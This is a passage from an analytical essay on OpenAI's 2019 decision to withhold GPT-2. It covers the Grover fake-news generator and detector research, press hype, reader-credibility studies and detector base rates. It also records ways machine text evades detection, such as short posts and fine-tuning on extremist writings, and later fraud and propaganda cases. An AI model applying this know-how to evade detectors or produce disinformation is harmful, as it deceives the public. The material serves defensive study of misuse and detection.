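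Zelikman thought the comparison failed because people mostly use pictures to support what they say in words. If they stopped trusting words, they would have little else to rely on. He disliked all the ways he thought people might adapt online. Websites could verify every user, which would threaten anonymity. Users could listen only to those they already trusted, which would create echo chambers. Or they could write longer and more complex posts, which would work only until models could write them too.

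He was most worried about astroturfing, the faking of public support, and the Photoshop argument is weakest there. Someone who knows that programs can write comments still can't tell which comments under an article are fake, and may end up ignoring the real ones too. According to Packt Hub, the security group AI Village cited a case from 2017, when bots posted millions of comments on a US regulator's website to oppose net neutrality. Researchers found them with a simple search for recurring patterns. AI Village said this search would not have worked if GPT-2 had written the comments, and wanted OpenAI to hold the model back for a proper review.

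### Howard's argument on both sides

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI group fast.ai, had helped develop the approach behind models like GPT-2 and had been warning about their misuse for some time. The day after the announcement, he published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) to make the case for release, which he thought nobody had yet done properly.

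But Howard also gave a reason to wait. In computer security, responsible disclosure is meant to prevent zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that defenders have had no time to prepare for. He was not sure he wanted AI researchers to treat zero-day threats as acceptable. He thought another organisation would need at least a couple of months to rebuild GPT-2, which left some time for discussion.

Howard thought the most likely serious misuse was a foreign power stepping up its disinformation campaigns. Such a power could easily afford the roughly $100,000 he estimated a model of its own would cost, but many of its targets could not, so withholding GPT-2 would shut them out. The only practical defence he could see was to use the same tools to identify disinformation and push back against it, and he expected this to work better if a large community could take part, as with Wikipedia and open-source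 software. He also argued that people needed access to the model to understand what it could and couldn't do.

Howard wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. Releasing it would bring malicious use sooner, but people would have fewer defences and less understanding if OpenAI withheld it.

EFF, which also wanted more openness, rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure altogether. A vendor can repair a software flaw, but not a society's vulnerability to fake news. Responsible disclosure also ends in publication, and OpenAI had given no date. EFF is right about the vendor, but a warning can still help websites prepare for large amounts of fake text, even if nobody can prevent it.

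Howard did not explain how having a text generator would help anyone recognise its output. Three months later, a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI tested whether it would.

### Grover

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built the tool they thought a propagandist would want, so that they could look for defences against it. Their model, Grover, has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three matching sizes of 124M, 355M and 1.5B parameters. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles.

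Grover is easier to steer than GPT-2, because it treats an article as five fields and learns how probable they are together:

$$p(\text{domain},\ \text{date},\ \text{authors},\ \text{headline},\ \text{body})$$

During training, each article's fields are split at random into two groups, and Grover learns to predict one group and then the other. This lets it write any field from whichever others the user supplies. Given a newspaper's web address, a date and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", it writes the article. It can then generate an author and replace the headline with a more realistic one.

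Zellers and colleagues paid people to rate ordinary news articles, articles from propaganda sites, and Grover's imitations of both, with 100 articles of each kind. Grover's imitations of ordinary news scored lower than the originals, but its imitations of propaganda scored higher for trustworthiness than the originals, at 2.42 out of 3 against 2.19. Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the ratings mostly measure style and don't show that readers believed the claims.

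For the detection experiment, they turned Grover into a classifier that labels an article as written by a human or a machine. They trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind and tested it on 8,000 others. They did the same with BERT and the two versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released by then. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Detector | Accuracy on text by Grover 1.5B | On text by Grover 355M | On text by Grover 124M |
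|---|---|---|---|
| Grover 1.5B | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover 355M | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| Grover 124M | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2 355M | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT-Large (340M) | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |

Zellers and colleagues report 92% accuracy for Grover against 73% for the best existing detectors, though their detailed results for the largest Grover put its rivals at about 70% or less. Part of the gap is due to size, because the winning detector was more than four times as large as any rival. When both had around 350 million parameters, Grover led GPT-2 by about nine points. Detectors also did badly against generators larger than themselves, which supports Howard's concern about defenders with small budgets.

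The explanation they suggest has to do with how programs choose words. Grover avoids absurd choices in the usual way, by drawing only from the most likely words, in its case those that together make up a share *p* of the probability. But people do sometimes use an unlikely word. The chance that a human text of *n* words never leaves the likely set is about

$$p^{\,n}$$

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" mainly used a *p* of 0.96, which restricts Grover at each step to the most likely words, those that together account for about 96% of the probability. The chance that a person would write 500 words without once going outside that range is about one in 700 million. A detector can therefore recognise the program's text by its lack of unlikely words, provided that the detector assigns similar probabilities to words. This may be why Grover was the best at recognising its own text.

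The test was favourable in some ways, because the detector started from an earlier snapshot of the generator. Nobody else would have that snapshot if a propagandist had trained the model privately. But a Grover detector trained only on Grover's articles also recognised news written by the full GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, so the method isn't limited to models closely related to the detector.

Defenders may also have only a few examples of an attacker's text. When detectors were trained on between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover model, detection accuracy stayed around 50%. It rose to about 78% when Zellers and colleagues added articles from the 355M version. This is evidence for publishing generators, but it also supports staged release, since the added articles came from a smaller model.

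Short texts are harder to classify. By the same formula, a human text of 50 words has about a one in eight chance of containing no unlikely word, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that a machine wrote the text. Lowe had predicted this difficulty in February. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites later work by Adelani and colleagues in which neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately detect fake product reviews.

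### Publishing to researchers or to everyone

Zellers and colleagues concluded that releasing generators is critical, because keeping them private would leave "little recourse against adversarial attacks". OpenAI answered that publishing a model also helps attackers. A member of its policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, accepted that AI researchers could help a lot with detection. But Robin said those researchers had no idea how someone might use a model to topple governments in East Africa, so OpenAI also consulted disinformation experts.

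A researcher at an academic laboratory told Shevlane that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Shevlane doubts that websites would pay to run everything through a detector or that users would accept it. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, conceded that detectors depend on platforms being willing to use them.

Shevlane also asked Zellers why releasing Grover with its detector would make the world safer, when handing out a thousand machine guns and a thousand bulletproof vests would not. Zellers agreed that he wouldn't give everyone a machine gun, but said he would let researchers have them. He had handled Grover similarly. In May his team published the training code, the smaller generators and detectors of every size, but gave the largest generator only to researchers who asked by email. He vetted them largely by looking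 up their names on Google. The team made the largest generator public in September, once other large models were available.

The Grover results are a good argument for giving researchers the weights, but a weaker one for releasing them to everyone, since a website can run a detector without having the generator. The critics disagreed about how widely OpenAI should release the model. Zhang wanted full publication, though he would have accepted a short delay with a fixed date. EFF asked OpenAI to give the full model to academics, at least. Zelikman's view was close to EFF's. He defended OpenAI but thought it should share the model with some non-profit institutions under contract.

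OpenAI's early offers of access fell well short of what such research needed. Zellers told Shevlane that his group had applied for access to GPT-2 and OpenAI had offered a demonstration version of the second- or third-largest model, without the weights or any control over how it chose words. The group decided it couldn't study detection on those terms and built Grover, which was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news.

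## The charge that withholding GPT-2 was publicity

Before OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, a few news organisations had tried the full model, while hardly any AI researchers outside OpenAI had heard of it. Many researchers concluded that OpenAI had withheld the model to get into the news. That accusation combines several claims, each of which could be true without the next: that the press exaggerated, that OpenAI gained from the coverage, and that OpenAI withheld the model for that purpose.

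### How the news was made

OpenAI emailed information about GPT-2 to selected journalists under an embargo, meaning they agreed to publish nothing before a set time. The Next Web describes embargoes as normal practice. The embargo explains why so many stories came out together on 14 February. About half of the email concerned the model and half the ethics of releasing such models in general. The Next Web thought that OpenAI should have kept the two subjects separate, and that it had manipulated the press, intentionally or not.

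Some journalists could also test the model. *OpenAI’s New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (Vincent, 2019) says OpenAI gave temporary access to several publications, including The Verge, which ran the article. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) drew on another such test. Wired tried the model too, according to the World Economic Forum (2019). The BBC wrote a prompt, and the continuation OpenAI supplied appeared with *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI* (Lee, 2019).

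Reporters mostly tried the misuses that OpenAI had warned about. Wired typed in the names of Hillary Clinton and George Soros and got a political conspiracy theory. The Verge entered an antisemitic sentence and got several more. MIT Technology Review opened its story with a fake news report in which Russia declares war after Donald Trump fires a missile by accident. Bloomberg's *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019) began with Russian interference in the 2016 US election.

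OpenAI's staff contributed to the alarm. David Luan, the vice president of engineering, told Wired that a malicious person could use the model to generate "high quality fake news". He told The Verge that OpenAI would next feed GPT-2 more data, and that he was interested to see what happened "and maybe a little scared". Clark was more careful about timing, telling MIT Technology Review that the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which he thought might take one or two years.

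The articles themselves described the model's limits fairly well. Vincent wrote that people could usually recognise its text as machine-made because it strayed off topic. MIT Technology Review found that the model often produced gibberish that was coherent only on the surface. In the BBC's demonstration, the model named the organiser of a protest march Paddy Power, which is the name of a chain of betting shops. Most of the exaggeration was in the headlines, as The Next Web also concluded.

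### How "concerns" became "too dangerous to release"

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was withholding the model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear there, and no OpenAI employee uses it in the quotations printed by The Verge, MIT Technology Review or the BBC. It came from headlines, and changed as other outlets repeated it:

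- On 14 February, The Guardian's headline said that the generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators". Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* (2019) repeated it the same day.
- Wired called its story *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public*.
- On 15 February, the Independent dropped "may be" but still credited the creators, in Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*.
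- The same day, Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be “too dangerous to release”* (2019) put the phrase in quotation marks, as if somebody had said it.
- An undated newsletter article, The Hustle's *OpenAI says its new robo-writer is too dangerous for public release*, made OpenAI the speaker.
- In November, when the full model came out, The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share* did the same.

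The Guardian's version was a reasonable summary, since a laboratory that withholds a model for fear of misuse presumably thinks releasing it may be too dangerous, at least for now. But OpenAI had also written that it was not sure it was making the right decision, and the headlines that left out "may be" presented an uncertain judgment as a finding.

OpenAI disputed the finding. According to The Next Web, it said on the record that it had not meant journalists to think GPT-2 was known to be dangerous, only that it wasn't completely sure the model was safe. It added that it was more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2. That general concern is a weak reason to withhold GPT-2, but it makes more sense if OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent, as its staff later told Shevlane.

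On 8 April 2026, the Hacker News user surprisetalk reposted a February 2019 Slate article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*. Commenters connected it with Anthropic's decision to restrict access to its new Mythos model. Other posts that year credited the phrase "too dangerous to release" to Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director in 2019 and now runs Anthropic.

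The 2019 texts don't support that attribution. The announcement Amodei co-signed does not contain the phrase, and he played down the model in his interview with The Verge. When Luan praised an essay in which GPT-2 argued against recycling, Amodei pointed out the model did this well only "a small fraction of the time". He also said its translations were nowhere near as good as those of specialised systems. He could have used the phrase in conversation, but quoting him as saying it requires a source from the time.

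### The charge and OpenAI's answers

The critics did not rely only on headlines. Matt Gardner, who had complained that journalists but not researchers saw the large model, inferred from the embargo that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". Lipton also thought it likely that OpenAI had orchestrated the coverage, since the big stories appeared at the same time as its own post. He called Clark, accurately, a "communications-manager-turned policy-director". Lipton saw a pattern, because OpenAI had previously got into the *New York Times* with a finding he considered unsurprising, that a program trained towards the wrong goal will do the wrong thing.

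OpenAI chose which samples to showcase, and Zhang also complained that it argued for the danger from a handful of them. EFF wrote that OpenAI had published only a list of general risks, not a rigorous assessment. Together, these complaints amount to a serious charge that OpenAI asked people to believe in a danger based on examples it had picked, then cited that danger as its reason for not letting them check.

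When Lee looked for independent opinions for the BBC, one expert called the announcement "hyperbolic". Another said OpenAI's publicity efforts had "negative implications for academics" and pointed out that the paper had not been peer reviewed. Ben Recht of Berkeley said OpenAI had a lot of money and produced "a lot of parlour tricks", but he also thought it incredibly important for AI researchers to consider the consequences of their work.

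OpenAI had disclosed some of the things its critics held against it. In the announcement, it admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" of samples and described the model's failures. It also published unselected samples. A company that only wanted to impress people could have left this out. Still, the disclosure did OpenAI little harm, because most of the public saw only the headlines.

In the announcement, OpenAI also thanks eleven people, including Sam Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, for comments on drafts. So OpenAI did consult some outside academics about the text, but commenting on a draft is very different from testing the model. Clark's earlier job helps explain why the launch was so effective, but it is much weaker evidence of why OpenAI withheld the model.

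Shevlane suggests why researchers would have suspected hype even if OpenAI had been entirely sincere. A laboratory that warns about a new capability is also claiming to have created one, and scientists get credit for new capabilities. Academics already resented industry laboratories for marketing their papers better and collecting more than their share of citations. To them, OpenAI's warning was a bid for credit. If Shevlane is right, the suspicion was so predictable that it is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives.

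### Whether OpenAI gained

OpenAI did gain attention, and MIT Technology Review wrote in August 2019 that the affair had catapulted it into the public eye. The announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. The attention also served OpenAI's stated aim of starting a discussion. Howard wrote that the wider community became aware of the problem of misuse only when OpenAI showed what a language model could do.

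It is harder to show that the coverage brought in money. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise more capital, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest a billion dollars. The timing suggests a link only weakly, because an investor on that scale had better information than newspaper headlines. Microsoft may well have cared about GPT-2's results, but OpenAI could have demonstrated those by releasing the model.

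A full release would have attracted publicity too. The commenter yaroslavvb in the 2026 Hacker News thread had trained a related model outside OpenAI with Ben Mann and originally planned to publish the weights. Looking back, he thought the main value of publishing them would have been publicity. The publicity OpenAI gained by withholding GPT-2 is therefore only the coverage beyond what an open release would have got. That extra coverage was probably large in the general press, since a laboratory publishing a better language model is not much of a story.

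But OpenAI also lost goodwill. CSET reports that many machine learning researchers saw the decision as a deliberate effort to create hype, while people in AI policy and governance mostly welcomed it. OpenAI recruited from the researchers and depended on them for its scientific reputation, but its policy team wanted influence with the policy community. Whether OpenAI gained overall depends on how much it valued its standing with each group.

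OpenAI seems to have expected the hostility. Cameron, Shevlane's senior source at the company, recalled thinking that withholding the model would be awful for everyone and said that "we weren't naive about how badly this would pan out". He said this after the hostile reaction, so hindsight may have shaped his account.

### Whether gain was the motive

OpenAI was open about wanting attention, since it meant to provoke a debate. But the same interviews and embargoed email publicized both the issue and the company, so we can't infer from the press campaign which of them OpenAI cared about more. Its staff's actions out of public view are better evidence.

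Yaroslavvb wrote that he and Mann kept their weights closed because "our OpenAI friends pushed us" to. If his memory is right, people at OpenAI were privately discouraging releases, which brought them no publicity. This fits a real concern about misuse, but it would also fit a wish to stay ahead of other developers. OpenAI's free release of its own full model in November counts against that second explanation, and against another commenter's theory that OpenAI objected only to people using its models without paying.

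OpenAI's leaders had expected to publish less well before GPT-2. Brockman, Sutskever and colleagues (2024) published an email from early 2016 in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced. In the same message he defended sharing everything in the short term as a help with recruitment. So the idea of withholding research was not invented for the GPT-2 launch, but OpenAI's leaders did think about publication partly in terms of what it did for the organisation. (OpenAI chose which emails to publish, in answer to a lawsuit from Musk.)

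Karen Hao's reporting also points to mixed motives. She spent three days at OpenAI's office for an article published in MIT Technology Review in February 2020, and returned to the visit in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reports that she found "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses" and its conduct in private. In Hao's article, OpenAI insists that GPT-2 was not a stunt and that it had agreed on the experiment after a series of internal debates. But she quotes an internal document that says OpenAI must become the most trusted source on AI if it wants to influence governments. The document shows how much OpenAI cared about its reputation, but not that it withheld GPT-2 to improve it.

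In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as an example of outsized caution. Brundage, who had left the company the year before, publicly objected that the caution had been reasonable given what people knew in 2019 (Fortune, 2025). Both sides assumed that OpenAI had withheld the model out of caution. Neither is a neutral witness, but by then OpenAI had little to gain from defending the old decision and didn't try to.

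On this evidence, OpenAI probably did worry about misuse and want to set an example, and it was happy to have the attention. There is little direct evidence that it withheld the model mainly to promote itself. Even Lipton, one of its harshest critics, thought the staff might have been genuinely worried when they saw the fake articles.

OpenAI's internal messages from the weeks before the announcement could settle whether it withheld GPT-2 for publicity, especially if they showed whether the decision to withhold the model came before the press plan. Messages in which executives proposed withholding it to win coverage or investors would prove the critics right. A record of staff arguing about misuse during 2018, with the press plan added at the end, would support Cameron's account.

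Musk's lawsuit shows that records of this sort exist. According to The Verge (2026), it revealed emails between Sam Altman and Sutskever and entries from Brockman's diary. But the case concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, and Musk had left before GPT-2 came out. The judge dismissed his claims in May 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, without having to decide why OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

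## Could GPT-2 do the harm that was feared?

People could test OpenAI's warning regardless of its motives. GPT-2 could do serious harm only if readers believed its text, users could adapt the model to their own purposes, websites failed to filter out its text, and somebody made the effort to misuse it. OpenAI and its partners collected some evidence on each point during 2019. How people use text generators became much clearer years later, when they had far better ones.

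### How credible readers found the text

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, a privacy advocate, ran the main studies of readers. They described the first in a August 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article, which survives as a reprint in Majalla, *Not Your Father’s Bots*. They imagined a campaign in which a person writes the opening of a false story and GPT-2 generates the rest. To imitate this, they gave the model the first two paragraphs of a real *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations, and picked the three that seemed most convincing. They used the 355M model, the version that the public could download at the time.

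They then surveyed 500 people. Each read the two real paragraphs, followed by one of the three continuations or by the rest of the real article. Of those who got the best continuation, 72% found the text credible, compared with 83% for the real article. For the worst continuation, the figure was 58%. About a quarter of the people who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and about the same proportion said so of the continuation that readers found least credible.

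The 72% measures what GPT-2 and a person can do together. It is the result for the best of three texts, which were themselves the best of 20, and every reader had just read two paragraphs of genuine *Times* reporting. Kreps and McCain defended the selection by arguing, fairly, that a real campaign would also throw out the nonsense.

Selecting usable output also takes work, which matters because OpenAI's main worry was that text would become cheap to produce. Suppose it takes two minutes to read and judge a continuation. Judging twenty would take 40 minutes, so getting three usable articles from them would take about 13 minutes each. For someone who needs an hour to write such an article, that cuts the time by a factor of four or five, far short of the hundredfold drop that Clark had used as an illustration. A propagandist would have to publish the output unread to get close to that.

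Kreps and McCain tested this case later in the year. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same article. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text, but nobody selected the better stories. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total from 3–12 to 1–10.

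| Model | Mean credibility score (1 to 10) | Equivalent average answer (1 to 4) | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 2.69 | |
| 774M | 6.72 | 2.91 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 2.97 | 0.19 |

These scores can't be compared with the 72%, which is the share of readers who called one selected text credible. A score of 6.91 means the average answer was just under three out of four. Kreps and McCain reported no score for a real article in this survey, so the survey ranks the models against each other but doesn't show how close any of them came to a journalist's writing.

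Many readers commented that they couldn't follow a logical thread through the story, and one pointed out that a story from the 355M model described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but no reader wrote that they thought a machine was the author. According to Solaiman and colleagues, many readers noticed mistakes and then explained them away because the story sounded plausible. Larger models improved mainly in accuracy, which mattered less to readers than believability. This may be why the scores are so close.

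### Credible text and changed minds

Readers can find an article credible without changing their opinions. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) tested whether GPT-2's text influenced views on policy. In one experiment, they used immigration stories from the *Huffington Post*, Fox News and the Associated Press, and showed people either the original, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a notice that it was machine-made. People mostly trusted the story that suited their own politics, although no outlet was named. The notice made Republicans trust the *Huffington Post* version less, but it didn't affect Democrats' already low opinion of the Fox version. Kreps and colleagues reported that none of the stories changed attitudes towards immigration.

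OpenAI had some stake in this result. It had given Kreps and McCain early access under a non-disclosure agreement and employed Brundage, though Kreps paid for the research from her own funds. The paper came out a year after the full model, so readers of the November 2019 announcement did not have it.

It is hard to change anyone's mind about immigration, especially with a single article. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a study of GPT-3, got a different result with short messages about withdrawal from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. Some respondents changed their positions after reading five messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. Both findings can be right, because GPT-3 was much stronger than GPT-2 and most people probably have less fixed opinions on those two topics than on immigration.

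Propagandists may not need to change anyone's mind either. Kreps and McCain make this point in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, which describes Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election as an effort to deepen existing divisions. Propagandists can also produce so much noise that people stop listening. An experiment that measures changes of opinion after one article can't detect either effect, so the immigration result is reassuring only about persuasion.

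### Whether the small last step justified release

In November, OpenAI cited the gap between 6.72 and 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. The argument is that a slightly more credible model gives a propagandist little extra help if the public already has one that readers find nearly as credible.

As far as it goes, I think most readers would accept this.

 

But the gain from 355M to 774M was more than three times as large as the gain from 774M to 1.5B, and OpenAI had published 774M in August, before Kreps and McCain ran the survey that measured it. If OpenAI had had the survey results in August, they could have been an argument for waiting, but by November they could only show that the remaining step was small.

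Measuring each release against the last one could also let a developer divide any increase in risk into steps small enough to pass. The score rose by 0.84 in total from 355M to 1.5B, but comparing only neighbouring sizes doesn't show that total to the person deciding.

The gap of 0.19 is also uncertain. It was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain presumed it would be with more respondents. If scores typically varied by about two points from reader to reader, which is plausible on this scale, 200 readers per model would give the difference only to within about 0.4 either way. The true gap could then be zero or nearly as large as the earlier step. Kreps and McCain also tested the models one after another, starting with the smallest, so some of the differences may come from who happened to answer each survey.

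The full 1.5B model's advantage was mostly in its best stories. Nineteen of its 200 readers gave top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. That difference should matter to a campaign that selects its texts. But when Kreps and McCain hand-picked stories from both models in an earlier test, readers rated the two about equally, at around 75%, which was statistically similar to the real article. The evidence therefore supports OpenAI's narrow claim that the 1.5B model was little more credible than the 774M model. It does not show that either model was safe, and credibility was only one of the things that could change with size.

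### Propaganda for a cause

An ordinary GPT-2 model drifts off topic and has no consistent point of view. A propagandist would want a model that stays on message. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute's extremism centre tested whether fine-tuning could produce such a model. Solaiman and colleagues include the study as an appendix.

The Middlebury researchers collected writings and speeches from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism) and fine-tuned a separate model on each collection. They generated about 50 longer texts from each model, all beginning with the same neutral phrase, and checked whether the texts matched the ideology of the source material.

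They had no good way to score ideology directly, so they measured vocabulary. One of their measures, tf-idf, picks out the words that distinguish a text from others:

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d)=\text{tf}(w,d)\times\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

Here tf is how often the word *w* occurs in text *d*, *N* is the number of texts, and df is the number of texts that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text, such as "the", scores zero, while a word that one movement uses often and the others never use scores high. The ten highest-scoring words for each fine-tuned model matched its ideology, while those for the ordinary GPT-2 covered a mixture of subjects. The researchers also had a program sort the texts into four groups by topic, and the groups largely followed the four ideologies. With a second sorting method, all four topics except the white supremacist one were easy to recognise.

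A model could pass these tests by using the right words in meaningless sentences. The Middlebury researchers also read the texts and found the arguments fairly consistent with the sources. But one model, unlike a human propagandist, mistakenly argued against its own side for several lines, apparently because its source material included opponents' arguments to rebut them.

The study showed that fine-tuning can make GPT-2 write consistently from one political viewpoint. It did not test whether such text would recruit anyone, and the researchers were still planning their survey of readers when they wrote in October 2019. They thought extremists would be less interested in fake news articles than in flooding comment sections, which GPT-2 could already do well enough because a comment only has to be roughly relevant.

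### Why 95% accuracy is not enough

The credibility of machine-made text would matter much less if websites could reliably recognise it. In May 2019, OpenAI published a simple detector that classifies text as human or machine-made using tf-idf-weighted counts of single words and word pairs. On a test set that was half human text, it was right 88% of the time for the 124M model but only 74% for the 1.5B model, so the larger model's word choices were harder to tell from a person's.

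Those figures are for text drawn from the model's whole vocabulary. When the model chose only among the 40 most likely words at each step, the same detector was right 97% of the time for the 124M model and 93% for the 1.5B model. But Solaiman and colleagues cite work by Ippolito and others in which human raters found text from a restricted vocabulary harder to recognise as machine-written, presumably because it contains fewer absurd words. So a spammer who makes the text look better to readers may also make it easier for a program to detect.

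OpenAI released a better detector in November, made by training RoBERTa on examples of human and GPT-2 text. RoBERTa is a language model that is built to analyse text and is poor at writing it. The detector recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy. It also outperformed a GPT-2 model of the same size trained for the same job, which partly contradicts the Grover developers' finding that a generator is the best detector of its own text. A defender still needs many examples of the generator's text, but OpenAI could publish those without publishing the weights.

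The detector's 95% accuracy depends on favourable conditions. A version trained only on text generated by choosing each word from the forty most likely did no better than chance on text sampled from the whole vocabulary. Training on more varied samples largely solved that problem. Short text was harder to deal with, as accuracy reached 90% only at about 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. Fine-tuning also made detection harder, and the Middlebury researchers found that Grover's public detector missed most of the text from their fine-tuned models.

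Even under good conditions 95% is too low, as OpenAI recognised. In August, OpenAI wrote that a working system would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. The reason is that most posts are written by people. Let *s* be the share of posts that are synthetic and *a* the detector's accuracy on both kinds. Then the share of flagged posts that really are synthetic is

$$\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)(1-a)}$$

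If 100 of the 10,000 posts a website receives are synthetic, a detector with 95% accuracy catches 95 of them. But it also flags 5% of the 9,900 human posts, or 495, so only 95 of its 590 flags are correct.

| Accuracy on both kinds | Synthetic posts caught (of 100) | Human posts flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
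| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 1 | 99% |

This problem gets worse as synthetic text gets rarer. If only ten of the 10,000 posts are synthetic, even a detector that is 99.9% accurate is wrong on about half of the posts it flags. A website that deleted every flagged post would silence many real people.

Detection is more useful for judging a whole network of accounts. Grover's detector missed most of the fine-tuned propaganda, but it almost never flagged human text as machine-written. Suppose it detects just 2% of a network's synthetic posts and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones. It would then flag about 20 of 1,000 posts if the network is automated and about one if it isn't, so 20 flags would be a good reason to investigate. Websites can also look at how fast an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address and which accounts are connected.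 They already used such signals against human trolls, and Solaiman and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that better text doesn't hide these signals.

### Who was trying to misuse it

OpenAI monitored forums and found amateurs and small-time spammers, the lower two of its three tiers of attackers, discussing misuse of GPT-2, but it found no cases of them misusing it.

A few details from Solaiman and colleagues make this more convincing for the lower tiers. The people who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little understanding of machine learning. OpenAI saw only a handful of explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. Hobbyists had connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to Discord, a chat service, and had published their programs, which a troll could have adapted. But by November people were discussing spam and phishing instead, and OpenAI still saw nobody writing code for either. It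 concluded that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than it had thought.

One obstacle to misuse was that GPT-2 did not reliably produce a convincing message without supervision. A phishing email has to ask for a specific thing, and a model that drifts off topic is poorly suited to writing one. Solaiman and colleagues expected the danger to grow once somebody built an easy-to-use public interface. They compared such an interface to LOIC, a program that let people without technical skills help knock websites offline.

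State-backed groups, the top tier, don't plan on open forums. Solaiman and colleagues do mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but they don't name the governments or their purposes. The experiments show that groups OpenAI could not observe were interested, though not that any of them carried out an attack. A successful operation with GPT-2 in 2019 might have gone unnoticed, since the model ran on its user's own computer and the detectors of the time were unreliable.

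### What people did with better models

In June 2024, in issue 375 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark revisited the list of misuses from February 2019. He wrote that all of them had happened, but mostly much later and with significantly better systems, and that so far they had mattered less than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use was probably one missing from the list, which was people filling the internet with low-grade text to make money.

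Clark thought he had pictured the wrong attacker. He and his colleagues had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, but very few organisations are as skilled as OpenAI. Misuse grew when chatbots such as ChatGPT let anyone use a model by typing a request. This fits the prediction about an easy interface, although OpenAI did not say in 2019 that it would build the interface itself.

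Since 2024, OpenAI has regularly published threat reports with many examples of accounts it banned for misuse. Its later models run on its own computers, so it can see what scammers and propagandists ask for, which it could never do with GPT-2.

Fraud provides the clearest support for the argument about cheap labour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the victims, and human scammers using ChatGPT later took over to pressure them for money. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. Another group invented law firms and impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's complaints centre to defraud people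 who had already lost money to fraud. OpenAI had predicted this kind of impersonation in 2019 but, as Clark admitted, had done no experiment on it.

The other forecasts also came true. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a comment-spamming operation that apparently came from the Philippines. Its October report describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing. OpenAI also found that attackers mostly added AI to methods they already had.

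Political propaganda has been less successful than the fraud. In its first report on influence operations, published in May 2024, OpenAI said that its models had not significantly increased any operation's audience. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that writing is not the main difficulty. A propagandist also has to get the text in front of people in a way that seems credible, and a language model doesn't help much with that.

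Later cases mostly support his view. OpenAI (2025) reported that the main X account of a Russian operation aimed at Africa had 172 followers, and that no post had been reposted more than four times. The February 2026 report describes something close to a natural experiment, in which a Russian network used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments and posted them from different accounts. Some comments got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. The same model had written all of them, so OpenAI attributed most of the difference to the popularity of the accounts.

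Influence campaigns also still use human labour. The same report describes a Chinese campaign against dissidents and critics that involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. An operator asked ChatGPT to help plan an attack on Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. The operators also used Chinese models running on their own machines, where OpenAI could not stop them.

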